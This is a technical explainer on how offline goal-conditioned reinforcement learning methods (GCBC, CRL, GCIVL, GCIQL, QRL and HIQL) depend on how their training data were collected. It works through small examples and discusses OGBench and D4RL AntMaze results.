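# How sensitive offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is to the way its data were collected

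## What is being compared, and what does data quality mean?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the control program of a robot, by trial and error: the agent acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recordings that a person, a script or another controller made earlier, and it cannot test its guesses in the environment. In the goal-conditioned version, the recordings also carry no rewards, and the trained agent must reach whatever state a user requests. This setting is appealing partly because diverse but imperfect data are much cheaper to collect than curated expert demonstrations, as Park, Frans and colleagues note in *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark built for this setting.

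The drawback of learning offline is that it depends on whoever collected the data. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier, widely used set of offline datasets and found that the performance of methods at the time depended strongly on how the data were collected. This finding doesn't explain why a given method fails on a given dataset. The method may be estimating the wrong quantity, the data may lack something that no method could supply, or a later training step or poor tuning may be at fault.

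### A robot in a maze

A standard test in this field puts a four-legged robot in a walled maze. At each time step the robot has a *state*, which in OGBench's AntMaze environment is 29 numbers, including its x–y position and joint angles. It takes an *action*, 8 numbers that drive the joints, and the simulator computes the next state. A *trajectory* is the record of alternating states and actions from one run, up to the point where recording stops. A *policy* is a rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so one network can steer the robot to different places in the maze, depending on the goal the user gives.

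The policy that generated the recordings is the *behavior policy*. It may be a mixture of several policies, and the learner has no access to it. The recordings show that the robot turned left at a junction, but not which destination it was heading for.

Formally, Park and colleagues ask for a policy π(a | s, g) that maximizes, for every goal g, the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = g),

where the indicator 1(sₜ = g) equals one when the robot is at the goal and zero otherwise. (In continuous spaces the indicator needs a more careful definition, but the idea is the same.) The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes late arrival worth less. If the episode ends on arrival, only one term of the sum survives. With γ = 0.99, reaching the corner after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and reaching it after 500 steps is worth 0.007. Differences between far-off goals therefore become very small numbers,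 and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, name discounting and sparse rewards as the reasons why learned values guide a robot unreliably over long distances.

Since the recordings come without goals, training has to supply them. *Goal relabeling* treats a state found in the data as if it had been the goal. If the robot was at the dock at step 100 and passed the far corner at step 300, the steps between become an example of how to get from the dock to the corner, whatever task the robot was doing. A trajectory of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such pairs of an earlier and a later state. Training can also draw goals at random from the whole dataset, which may pair a start and a goal that no single trajectory connects.

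A *value function* estimates how well a policy will reach a goal from a given state, or from a given state and first action. The estimate depends on which policy is assumed to act afterward. Suppose a robot is at a junction in a maze and wants to reach the far corner. The shortest route takes 60 steps if it turns right and 200 if it turns left. In the recorded data, every robot that turned right wandered and took 400 steps, while those that turned left took 200. The *behavior value* (Q^β), which assumes that the behavior policy acts after the first turn, is 0.02 for right and 0.13 for left at γ = 0.99. The *optimal value* (Q*), which assumes the best possible policy afterward, is 0.55 for right and 0.13 for left. The agent therefore turns left if it maximizes the behavior value and right if it maximizes the optimal value.

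A further step, *policy extraction*, trains a policy from the value function, because the robot cannot try every combination of eight continuous numbers at each step to find the one that scores best. One common method imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high values. Another adjusts the policy toward high-scoring actions, with a penalty for straying from the recorded ones.

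Three families of methods recur in the experiments. The supervised family, represented here by goal-conditioned behavioral cloning (GCBC), trains a policy to imitate the action that preceded the relabeled goal, without learning values. The contrastive family, represented by contrastive RL (CRL), learns to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states drawn at random, in effect estimating the behavior value. Temporal-difference (TD) methods fit the value estimate at one state to the reward plus the estimate at the next state. Those considered here are goal-conditioned implicit V-learning and Q-learning (GCIVL and GCIQL) and the two-level hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL), which do this in a way that approximates the optimal value. Quasimetric RL (QRL), which does not fit neatly into any of these families, learns shortest-path distances under the triangle inequality.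 Like the TD methods, it is meant to find the best route instead of the recorded one.

### How OGBench scores a method

Most of the numbers below are *success rates*, the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Each OGBench task has five fixed pairs of start and goal, with slight random variation between episodes. Every 100,000 training steps, Park and colleagues run the agent 50 times on each of the five goals. They average the last three evaluations (at 800,000, 900,000 and one million steps for agents that receive state vectors, and at 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 for agents that see only pixels), which gives 750 episodes per trained agent. They repeat the training with 8 random seeds for state inputs and 4 for pixels, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

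Ranking methods requires looking at the ± figure as well as the average. On one of the maze datasets, antmaze-teleport-explore, GCIVL scores 32 ±2 and HIQL 34 ±15. The averages are close, but GCIVL scores near its average with every seed, while HIQL must have had some good runs and some poor ones. With eight seeds, the uncertainty of HIQL's average is about five points, so the two-point gap doesn't show that HIQL is better.

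A success rate also omits some differences in behavior. In the mazes, success depends only on the robot's distance from the goal location, and a slow agent scores the same as a fast one if both arrive before the time limit. An average of 20% can mean that the agent reaches every goal one time in five, or that it always reaches one goal and never the other four. Averaging over five goals is still a clear improvement on D4RL's mazes, which test a single goal.

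The scores also come from tuned agents. Park and colleagues kept most value-learning settings fixed but tuned policy extraction separately for each category of dataset. Algorithms differ in how much they depend on tuning. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tried 64 combinations of two settings on a medium-sized maze and found that 66% of them brought CRL to within a tenth of its best result, against 3% for GCIQL. The benchmark's table of baselines dates from October 2024, and newer methods, including Zhang and colleagues', have better reported results on many of the same tasks. The six baselines are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for judging what is now possible.

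### What the word "quality" covers

People who call a dataset good may mean that it records competent behavior or that it records varied behavior. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures these separately. Trajectory quality is the average return of the recorded trajectories, normalized to allow comparison across tasks. State-action coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. One dataset can have higher quality but lower coverage than another. In a five-by-five gridworld, for example, an expert that acts at random half the time reaches the goal much more directly than a policy that always acts at random, but the random policy visits the possible states and actions more evenly.

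For goal-reaching, two measures are too few. At least six properties matter, and each can change while others stay put.

**State coverage** is where the robot has been, which is related to but separate from what it did there. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) gives the two extremes. A fully random policy tries every kind of action, but only in the states it manages to reach. A deterministic policy may travel far, but it takes only one action in each state, so the data don't show what other actions would have done there. In a gridworld, coverage can be measured by counting distinct state-action pairs. The maze robot's state consists of 29 numbers that almost never repeat exactly, so its coverage has to be described more coarsely, such as by which corridors it entered and in which directions.

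**Directness** is how efficiently the recorded actions lead to some goal. Average return cannot measure this without a fixed task, and after relabeling, every trajectory succeeds at reaching its own last state. Trajectories still differ in how much of a detour they take. If a robot takes 400 steps over a 60-step route, its data cover the states along the way, but its actions are a poor example of how to reach the end. Even a skilled collector produces detours. A robot may walk directly from each random goal to the next, yet its positions at steps 100 and 900 may be only a few paces apart.

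People collecting data often add **action noise**, a random disturbance to the action the controller chose. Noise makes paths less direct, but it also widens coverage by pushing the robot into states the controller would never reach without it, so the dataset includes what happens there. The noise may be independent at each step or drift slowly, and the two kinds lead the robot to different states.

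**Trajectory length** limits how far apart a start and a relabeled goal can be within one recording. If no trajectory exceeds 200 steps, no recorded example links a start to a goal 600 steps away, and the agent must combine parts of different trajectories. Fu and colleagues give the example of a dataset with one path from A to B and another from B to C, from which an agent should learn to get from A to C. Park and colleagues call joining different trajectories to reach new goals *goal stitching*, and point out that it is needed even when every recorded trajectory is optimal. A dataset of perfectly direct trajectories can therefore still contain no example of the full route being tested.

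A collector is **Markovian** if its actions depend only on the current state, a property that is easy to overlook. The controllers that collected the D4RL maze data are not Markovian, because they follow a list of waypoints and remember which ones they have passed. The robot can therefore reach the same junction in the same posture twice and turn left the first time and right the second, and the dataset does not record the memory that explains the difference. Fu and colleagues warn that a method that assumes a Markovian collector will then misjudge how likely each action was.

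The last property is the **amount** of data, usually counted in recorded steps. OGBench's standard datasets hold between one and five million steps, and its code repository offers 100-million-step versions of some, made with the same collecting scripts. More data from one collector normally also widens coverage, so amount seldom changes alone. However, a large dataset doesn't guarantee coverage. OGBench's largest button puzzle has 16,777,216 possible button patterns, more than three times the number of steps in its standard dataset, and an agent will meet unrecorded patterns at test time.

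Three OGBench datasets from the same large maze, with the same robot, combine these properties differently.

| Dataset | Recorded steps | Trajectories | Steps in each | Noise (standard deviation) | What the collector pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| navigate | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | one random goal after another |
| stitch | 1 million | 5,000 | 200 | 0.2 | a nearby goal |
| explore | 5 million | 10,000 | 500 | 1.0 | random directions |

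The navigate and stitch datasets have the same amount of data and the same noise, and differ mainly in trajectory length. If a method scores lower on stitch, the shorter trajectories are probably the cause. The explore dataset differs from navigate in several ways, since its data are noisier and less direct, its trajectories are shorter, and it has five times as much data. This comparison alone therefore can't show which property caused a lower score on explore. OGBench's robot-arm tasks have the same problem, because their two versions, play and noisy, differ both in the kind of noise and in whether the collector is Markovian.

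### "Expert" and "random" are recipes

The usual labels hide these differences. In D4RL's simpler locomotion tasks, "random" means the output of a randomly initialized policy. In the maze, such a policy would probably make the robot twitch near its starting point, giving varied actions but hardly any coverage of the corridors. The explore data are random in another sense, because a trained walker receives a new random direction every ten steps and so walks competently along an aimless route. Park and colleagues describe the resulting data as extremely low in quality yet high in coverage.

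The label "expert" is just as imprecise. Data from an expert that always runs from the dock to the far corner are ideal for that trip and useless for most others. The navigate data's collector is an expert at walking to random places, with some noise, and is not given the test goals. D4RL's "medium" data come from a policy that Fu and colleagues stopped training early, and its "medium-expert" data are equal parts expert and weaker data. None of these labels specifies trajectory length or coverage.

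Datasets from outside benchmarks may have no quality label. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that practical datasets often mix expert, mediocre and random trajectories in unknown proportions. It proposes a score that rates a dataset before any agent is trained on it, based roughly on how far the behavior departs from random action in ways that affect value. The score tracks the results of several offline methods well on D4RL's locomotion tasks, but each of those tasks has one fixed reward. When a robot must learn to reach any point in a maze, the random trajectories may be the only ones that visit some of the corridors.

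It is also doubtful that any single score could suit every method. In 6,750 training runs across six environments, *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that behavioral cloning competes with the best offline methods when trajectory quality is high, while unconstrained methods descended from the deep Q-network (a TD method) need high coverage to find a good policy. Methods that keep the learned policy close to the behavior policy did well with either high trajectory quality or high coverage. These were ordinary tasks in which the rewards fix how good a trajectory is. With relabeling, a trajectory that fails at one goal becomes a success at another, and how much a method gains from that depends on what it computes from the relabeled pairs.

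## Where does the data-collecting policy enter each method?

OGBench's six baselines learn from the same data but fit different quantities to it. To see how much each method depends on the behavior policy that collected the data, suppose that the networks are perfect and that the policy ran long enough for every frequency in the dataset to be exact. If changing the behavior policy would still change what a method learns, the dependence comes from the method itself, and neither more data nor a better network will remove it.

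### Two routes to one goal

From a state s, an agent can take route a or route b to a goal g, and the behavior policy tries them equally often. Route b always reaches g in 3 steps. Route a leads in one step to a state x, where one action reaches g, for a total of 2 steps, and every other action ends the episode elsewhere. At x, the behavior policy picks the action that reaches g with probability p. The environment is deterministic, episodes end at g, and γ is 0.99.

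The best plan is to take route a and then pick the right action at x. Its optimal value is γ² = 0.980, compared with γ³ = 0.970 for route b, and neither value depends on p. The behavior value of route a is pγ², because the behavior policy may pick the wrong action at x. Q^β is therefore higher for route a only if p exceeds γ. At p = 0.5, the behavior values are about 0.49 for a and 0.97 for b, so an agent that maximizes Q^β takes route b, which is longer.

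Here the mistake adds only a single step, which would not change the success rate. It matters more if the longer route is also risky. If a slippery patch on route b stopped the agent one time in ten, the behavior value would still be higher for b (0.87 versus 0.49), and the agent would fail in a tenth of its episodes although a safe route was available.

### GCBC: the behavior policy, reweighted

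GCBC looks for the policy π that maximizes the average of

log π(a | s, g),

where s and a come from a recorded step and g is a later state in the same trajectory. The best possible π gives each action the share it has among the recorded steps with that state and that relabeled goal. If β(a | s) is the behavior policy, Bayes' rule turns this share into

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · p(g | s, a) / p(g | s),

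where p(g | s, a) is how often g turns up as the relabeled goal after action a in state s. The collector enters twice, through its choice of a and through everything it did afterward.

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) connects this formula to value functions. If training draws the relabeled goal from k steps ahead with probability proportional to γᵏ, then p(g | s, a) equals the behavior policy's value, Q^β, up to a constant factor. GCBC then multiplies the behavior policy's action probabilities by Q^β without estimating a value.

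The rule for drawing goals matters, however. If training uses only the final state of each episode as the goal, a share p/(1+p) of the episodes that end at g took route a, so at p = 0.5 the cloned policy takes route a one third of the time. Even at p = 1 it takes route a only half the time, because arriving in 2 steps counts the same as arriving in 3. OGBench's GCBC draws the goal uniformly from all later states of the trajectory. A short episode has fewer later states, so g makes up more of them, and the share of route a at p = 0.5 rises to 43%. This advantage for shorter routes largely disappears in OGBench's maze recordings, which have a fixed length and continue after the robot has passed any given place. A state 800 steps ahead is as likely to become the goal as one 20 steps ahead, so a detour counts as much as a direct path.

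Cloning works very well at x because every recorded episode that passed through x and ended at g used the right action there. The cloned policy therefore always picks that action. At p = 0.5, it reaches g in every episode, compared with 75% for the behavior policy.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains why the gain is large at x and small at s. He studies exact imitation of successful trajectories, where success can mean arriving at a given goal, and proves that it never lowers the success rate of the policy that generated the data. The relative gain from a state is at least

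(standard deviation of Q^β over actions / mean of Q^β over actions)²,

with actions weighted by how often the behavior policy takes them and Q^β taken here as the plain probability of success. Russo names this quantity *action-influence*. At x, with p = 0.5, success is certain after one action and impossible after the others, so the action-influence is 1 and the success rate doubles. When the choice of action makes little difference, very little changes. Russo's example is a choice between two levers that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A collector that pulls each equally often succeeds in 50% of attempts, and imitating its successes raises this to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

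In a large maze, a single leg movement out of 1,000 rarely decides whether the robot arrives. Suppose the chance of success at each step varies by 1% of its average, depending on the action. The action-influence is then 0.0001 per step. Summed over the states on successful trajectories, as in Russo's first-order formula, this gives a relative gain of about 10% for 1,000 steps. A wandering robot that reached the corner 5% of the time would improve to about 5.5%. GCBC should therefore stay close to the behavior policy on undirected data, and do well only if that policy was already heading somewhere useful.

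Russo's guarantee compares the clone with the behavior policy as it appears in the pooled data, ignoring the collector's goal in each run. Eysenbach and colleagues compare the clone with a collector that knows its goal, which is a harder standard to meet. Suppose button A opens door 1 in 60% of attempts and door 2 otherwise, and button B does the reverse. A collector asked to open a particular door presses the better button 90% of the time and succeeds in 58% of attempts. The relabeled data pool the requests for both doors, so A and B appear equally often, and 60% of the attempts that opened door 1 used A. The clone therefore presses A 60% of the time when asked for door 1 and succeeds in 52% of attempts, compared with 58% for the real collector and 50% for one that ignores requests.

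In Eysenbach and colleagues' own counterexample, which has two tasks and a continuous action, the loss is about 13%. They attribute it to an averaging step implicit in the method, which mixes the actions the collector took for all its goals before reweighting them. This averaging hurts when goals share states but require different actions, as at a junction that robots cross on their way to many places. It does no harm when different goals lead through different states, and it can reduce estimation error when they require similar actions. The researchers note that a larger dataset will not remove the loss, because it comes from the distributions themselves.

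### CRL: the behavior value, maximized

CRL trains a function f(s, a, g) as a classifier. For a recorded state and action, it draws a positive example g⁺ from the states that followed in the same trajectory, with nearer states more likely, and a negative example g⁻ from the dataset at large. It then maximizes the average of

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a fixed s, a and g, positive examples arrive at the rate p(g | s, a) and negative ones at the rate p(g). The best classifier therefore assigns the probability p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)], which means that

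f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)].

If g is twice as common after this state and action as in the dataset overall, the classifier's probability is two thirds and f is log 2, or 0.69. Because the positives follow the γᵏ weighting, p(g | s, a) is again the behavior value up to a constant, and f equals log Q^β plus a term that depends only on g. That term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action scores highest.

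*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this result and describes the method as on-policy, because it estimates the value only for the policy that collected the data. The original method alternates between fitting f, improving the policy and collecting new data, so the behavior policy improves along with the learned one. Offline, CRL gets no new data, so it improves on the behavior policy only once, which makes it a one-step method.

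GCBC and CRL both use the behavior value, Q^β. GCBC shifts probability toward actions with high values, while CRL looks for the action with the highest value. Choosing the maximum helps when Q^β ranks the actions correctly and hurts when it doesn't. On Russo's levers, an exact CRL always pulls the better lever and collects the whole gain. On the two routes at p = 0.5, it always takes route b, the slower one, whereas GCBC takes the faster route at least some of the time.

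Pooling also affects CRL. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the learned value averages over all the goals the collector was pursuing. If one in ten of the robots that entered a corridor was heading for g and the others turned away before reaching it, the corridor's behavior value for g is about a tenth of what a robot trying to reach g would obtain. The ranking of actions may still be correct, because robots heading for g will have chosen the corridor toward it more often than the others. CRL learns from whole trajectories, which preserve this link between a robot's first turn and its eventual destination. A collector that picks random destinations and walks to them should therefore suit CRL much better than one that changes direction at random, even if both visit the same places.

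CRL draws each positive example from later in the same trajectory. With γ = 0.99, the positive is 100 steps ahead on average, and if the draw goes past the end of the recording, OGBench's version uses the last state. If no trajectory that passes through s reaches g afterward, then p(g | s, a) is zero for every action, and the ideal f does not distinguish between actions. Any success on such a pair comes from the network generalizing from similar pairs. The same holds for GCBC.

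### GCIVL and GCIQL: toward the best recorded action

TD methods need only one recorded step at a time. GCIVL fits a value V(s, g) to the target r + γV(s′, g), where s′ is the next recorded state and the reward r is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. This reward rescales the values in the two-route example without changing their order. Because the target uses only one step of data, training can pair that step with any goal. In OGBench, 50% of the goals for value learning are later states in the same trajectory, 30% are random states from the dataset, and 20% are the current state. Pairing steps with goals from other trajectories lets values spread from one trajectory to another where the two meet, which makes goal stitching possible.

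With an ordinary squared error, V would settle at the average of its targets, which is again the behavior value. GCIVL replaces the squared error with an expectile loss. With x as the target minus the current estimate, the loss is

κx² if x is positive, and (1 − κ)x² if x is negative.

At κ = 0.9, OGBench's setting for both methods, the loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so V settles near the top of the range of targets. *HIQL*, which uses the same loss, explains that V approaches the maximum over actions as κ tends to 1. The method never evaluates an action that isn't in the data, which protects it from the inflated values that networks often assign to unfamiliar actions.

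GCIQL fits Q(s, a, g) to r + γV(s′, g) with an ordinary squared error, and fits V(s, g) to Q(s, a, g) with the expectile loss.

At κ = 0.9, neither method fully reaches Q*, and the two-route example shows how much of the collector's influence is left. At x, a share p of the targets is high and the rest are low. The expectile gives the high target a weight of

κp / [κp + (1 − κ)(1 − p)],

which is 0.9 at p = 0.5 and only 0.5 at p = 0.1. The value of route a is γ² times this weight, and route a wins only if the result is above the value of route b. The table gives the p above which this happens, for the original route b and for one that takes 50 steps.

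| What the agent maximizes | Route b takes 3 steps | Route b takes 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | any p above 0 | any p above 0 |
| TD value with κ = 0.9 (GCIVL, GCIQL) | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| TD value with κ = 0.7 (HIQL) | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Q^β (CRL) | 0.99 | 0.62 |

When the two routes are almost equally long, the TD methods make the same choice as CRL at p = 0.5. When the shortcut saves a lot of time, they find it in much poorer data than CRL can use. It is therefore more accurate to say that GCIVL and GCIQL estimate a value between Q^β and Q*, at a point that κ determines, than to call them estimators of Q*.

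The differences grow with the number of decisions. Suppose a route has ten junctions, the behavior policy takes the right turn at each with probability one half, and every wrong turn is final. The behavior value of the route is about 0.1% of its optimal value, while the TD value is about 35% at κ = 0.9 and about 3% at κ = 0.7. In most mazes a robot can walk back from a wrong turn, so real differences will be smaller. Raising κ further would bring the estimate closer to the maximum but also make it depend on the few highest targets, some of which are high only because the network overestimates them.

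### Luck in the environment

So far, the behavior policy's choice at x has decided whether route a succeeds. Suppose instead that x has only one action, after which route a succeeds with probability p. The recorded states are the same as before, but now no agent can succeed on route a with probability higher than p, and the route's optimal value is pγ², or 0.49 at p = 0.5. If route b takes 50 steps, its value is 0.61, and the agent should take route b.

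GCIQL handles this case correctly because the squared error in its Q-function averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes, and the expectile applies only to differences between actions. GCIVL ignores actions when it fits values, so it again computes 0.88, and the agent takes route a, where it fails half the time. Park and colleagues explain in *HIQL* that recorded states alone cannot show whether a good outcome came from a good action or from luck, and that a value function fitted to them treats all luck as controllable. CRL counts what followed each action, so it computes 0.49 and chooses correctly. GCBC imitates the lucky episodes along with the others, and Russo warns that copying the actions of a successful trajectory does not reproduce its luck.

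OGBench includes a maze built to test this, where stepping into a black hole teleports the robot to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. In the 2024 baselines on navigate data, HIQL falls from 91% in the ordinary large maze to 42% in the teleport maze, QRL from 75% to 35%, and CRL from 83% to 53%. Park and colleagues read this as a sign of the optimistic bias of methods that have no separate Q-function. GCIVL, however, rises from 16% to 39%, slightly above GCIQL, which goes from 34% to 35%. Teleporters also shorten some journeys, which may help a method that struggles mainly with distance, so the comparison between the two mazes reflects both randomness and journey length.

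### QRL: the shortest path in the data

QRL learns a distance d(s, g), which need not be the same in both directions, and builds the triangle inequality into the network, so that d(s, g) can never exceed d(s, w) + d(w, g) for any intermediate state w. Training then solves

maximize the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states, while keeping the average of (d(s, s′) − 1)² over recorded steps at or below ε².

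The second line fixes the length of each recorded step at about 1. By the triangle inequality, if a chain of n recorded steps leads from s to g, then d(s, g) is at most n, even if the steps come from different trajectories. The first line pushes every distance up to its tightest limit, so the solution for d(s, g) is the length of the shortest chain of recorded steps from s to g.

If QRL's constraint holds exactly, how often the behavior policy took a step makes no difference. In the two-route example, d(s, g) is 2 for any p above 0, and QRL takes route a. OGBench's version sets ε to 0.05 and applies the constraint only on average, so frequency still has some influence. If all the slack goes to one step that makes up a thousandth of the data, that step's learned length can grow from 1 to about 2.6. If the step makes up a millionth, its length can reach about 51, which effectively removes a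 rare shortcut. QRL also treats every recorded transition as available on demand, including a lucky jump through a teleporter, so it is optimistic in random environments, as GCIVL is.

### HIQL: two policies from one value function

HIQL learns its value function as GCIVL does, with κ = 0.7, and then trains two policies from it. The upper policy takes the final goal and outputs a subgoal k steps ahead, with k = 25 in OGBench's ant mazes. The lower policy outputs an action for reaching that subgoal. The upper policy learns by imitating the states that the recorded robot reached k steps later, and the lower policy by imitating the robot's actions. Training gives more weight in both cases to the states and actions that raise the value.

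Park and colleagues use two levels to reduce mistakes when the goal is far away, a purpose that has little to do with the collector. They argue that at such distances a good action and a bad one lead to almost the same value, because the agent can correct a bad step at once, and errors in the learned value hide the difference. They analyze a line on which the agent can step left or right and the error in the value grows in proportion to distance. For a goal 100 steps away and an error of 10%, their formula gives a single policy a 44% chance of stepping the wrong way. With subgoals 10 steps apart, the chance for the two levels together is at most 16%.

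GCBC and the value-based methods have a similar difficulty with distant goals, because one action barely changes the final outcome. GCBC can therefore learn little from how actions affect outcomes, and noise can easily hide the signal that the value-based methods use. HIQL addresses the noise without changing what the value function estimates. If HIQL beats GCIVL on some dataset, the learning target is probably not the reason, because HIQL's lower κ puts its value slightly closer to Q^β.

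The data-collecting policy affects HIQL through the subgoals. The high-level policy learns from the states that recorded robots reached in k steps. In 25 steps, a robot that walks toward a goal travels farther than one that changes direction every 10 steps, so the subgoals in the second robot's data lie closer together and differ less in value.

### Learning target and coverage

The data-collecting policy can affect a method in two ways, which the two-route example separates. Changing p from 0.9 to 0.1 changes how often each transition occurs in the data, but not which transitions occur. If this changes a method's solution, the method depends on the data-collecting policy through its *learning target*. GCBC and CRL depend on the policy fully in this way, GCIVL, GCIQL and HIQL depend on it partially, and QRL does not in the ideal case.

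If p is 0, the data contain no step from x to g, so no method has any evidence for route a and all of them should take route b. This dependence through *coverage* affects every method, because none can compute the value of a step that never appears in the data. An agent whose network generalizes well might still find the missing step, but only by luck or because of similar steps elsewhere in the maze.

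With finite data, the boundary between the two is less sharp. If p is 1% and the recordings pass through x 100 times, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows the right action, and then even an agent with a perfect estimator of Q* takes the longer route. The maze robot's actions are continuous, so the exact best action is never in the data, and coverage means having examples close enough for the network to interpolate. In most of these methods, policy extraction also keeps the agent near the recorded actions, so an agent with an ideal value function can still reproduce some of the collecting policy's behavior.

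### What experiments should find

If the learning target matters in practice, a collecting policy that takes less direct routes through the same states should hurt GCBC and CRL more than the TD methods and QRL. One version of this test mixes expert trajectories with poor ones. As the expert share shrinks, GCBC and CRL should get worse, while the TD methods should perform well for longer and then fail once there are too few expert trajectories to cover the route. The table suggests that the TD methods would also decline gradually, with HIQL's value function more affected than GCIQL's.

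Shortening the trajectories should produce a sharper difference between the methods. GCBC and CRL have no target to learn from for a start and goal that no single trajectory connects, whereas the TD methods and QRL can join pieces of different trajectories. If CRL still succeeds on such pairs, its network is generalizing beyond its objective.

Adding noise to an expert's actions should help some methods and hurt others. The noise widens coverage, which helps all of them, but it also lowers the behavior value of every long route and gives GCBC worse actions to copy. Methods that learn values close to Q* should therefore tolerate, or even need, more noise than GCBC and CRL.

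Collecting more data with the same policy is the most direct way to tell the two kinds of dependence apart, because it fills gaps in coverage without changing p. If a method's success rate rises with the amount of data, coverage or estimation error was limiting it. If the success rate levels off well below another method's on the same data, missing data cannot be the whole reason, and the learning target, policy extraction or tuning may also be responsible.

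A poor result for a TD method would not by itself refute any of these predictions, because they describe ideal solutions. TD methods spread value backward one step at a time and can pick up errors at each of several hundred steps, while CRL takes the outcome directly from the recording. Park and colleagues found that CRL did much better than GCIQL in OGBench's mazes and asked whether the cause was the expectile loss or TD learning itself. The predictions will show up in success rates only if the advantage of a better target is larger than the error a method makes in estimating it.

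## What do the D4RL AntMaze results show?

For several years before OGBench appeared, researchers often compared goal-reaching methods on D4RL's AntMaze datasets. For each of the larger mazes, D4RL offers a "play" and a "diverse" dataset, which differ in how the collectors chose their destinations. Scores from two implementations of the same method on one dataset often differ more than one implementation's scores on the two datasets, so comparing the datasets is a less reliable test of sensitivity to data collection than it looks.

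### Same walker, different destinations

Fu and colleagues collected all six AntMaze datasets with the same kind of controller. A planner turns a route into a list of waypoints, and a goal-reaching policy walks the robot from one waypoint to the next. Each dataset has one million steps from a small maze (called umaze), a medium one or a large one.

The datasets differ in where the robot starts and where it goes. In the plain umaze dataset, it always walks from one fixed start to one goal. The diverse datasets, which exist for all three mazes, use random starts and destinations. In the play datasets, which exist for the medium and large mazes, the researchers picked both by hand, and the destinations don't necessarily include the test goal.

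The robot follows planned routes whether its destinations are random or hand-picked. Fu and colleagues plotted the recorded paths in the large maze and found that the robot went through each corridor several times. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) nevertheless describes the coverage as narrow, because a planner chose the routes. The two descriptions are compatible because the robot visits most of the maze but probably crosses each junction in a few typical ways and seldom takes a wrong turn, so the data contain little about what happens after a bad decision.

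### The 2022 contrastive RL experiment

Eysenbach and colleagues tested CRL on all six datasets in the 2022 paper that introduced it. To keep the policy close to the recorded actions, they added a cloning term, so that the policy maximizes

(1 − λ) · f(s, a, g) + λ · log π(a₀ | s, g),

where a is an action that the policy proposes and a₀ is the recorded one. At λ = 1 this is GCBC. They also trained several copies of f, called critics, and used the lowest of their estimates for each action. The table gives their results next to the baseline scores they took from earlier papers. IQL is implicit Q-learning, the TD method from which GCIVL and GCIQL derive.

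| Dataset | Cloning without goals | GCBC | CRL, 2 critics | CRL, 5 critics | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 54.6 | 65.4 | 81.9 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 45.6 | 60.9 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| medium-play | 0.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| medium-diverse | 0.0 | 67.3 | 72.5 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| large-play | 0.0 | 32.4 | 41.6 | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| large-diverse | 0.0 | 36.9 | 49.3 | 54.1 | 47.5 |

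CRL beat every baseline on five of the six datasets, but some of these wins are small. In the medium maze, it leads IQL by at most 2.5 points, which is within the reported ± figures. In the large maze, CRL leads by 9.0 points on play and 6.6 on diverse with five critics, but by only about 2 points on each with two. Most of that lead comes from the extra critics, which add 7.0 points on play and 4.8 on diverse. On the other four datasets, they change the score by between −2.1 and +2.2 points.

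Eysenbach and colleagues take this as a hint that harder tasks may need more capacity rather than TD learning. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from another explanation, which is that extra critics also discourage the policy from trying actions that are rare in the data. The critics are likely to disagree most on those actions, and the more they disagree, the further the lowest of their five estimates falls.

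The comparison with IQL also doesn't isolate the effect of learning the behavior value instead of something closer to the optimal value. CRL relabels goals, whereas IQL used only the benchmark's own reward, which is 1 at the test goal and 0 everywhere else. IQL extracts its policy through weighted imitation of recorded actions, while CRL searches for actions with high values of f. The IQL scores also come from an earlier release of the datasets, although Eysenbach and colleagues cite evidence that the release makes little difference to TD methods.

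A year later, *HIQL* (Park et al.) reported results for a version of IQL that does relabel goals. It scored 56.5 ±14.4 on large-play and 50.7 ±18.8 on large-diverse, against CRL's 48.6 and 54.1. Given the spread across seeds, the two methods are tied, so CRL's lead over TD learning disappeared in this fairer comparison. Relabeling may not account for the whole change, because this version of IQL, which OGBench calls GCIVL, also drops the separate Q-function.

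Goals made a much larger difference to cloning. Without a goal as input, the cloned policy never succeeds in the medium and large mazes, because nothing in its input indicates which of the recorded robots were heading for the test goal. With the goal as input, GCBC succeeds in 32% to 67% of episodes on the same datasets, so the zeros don't indicate poor data. In umaze, where the plain dataset records a single trip over and over, leaving out the goal lowers the success rate by only about 11 points.

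### The one large change of collector

The two umaze datasets differ more in how they were collected than the play and diverse datasets do, because one repeats a single trip and the other consists of random trips. They share the same maze, number of steps, type of controller and test. On the random trips, GCBC scores 4.5 points lower than on the repeated trip, CRL with five critics scores 2.2 lower, and IQL scores 25.3 lower.

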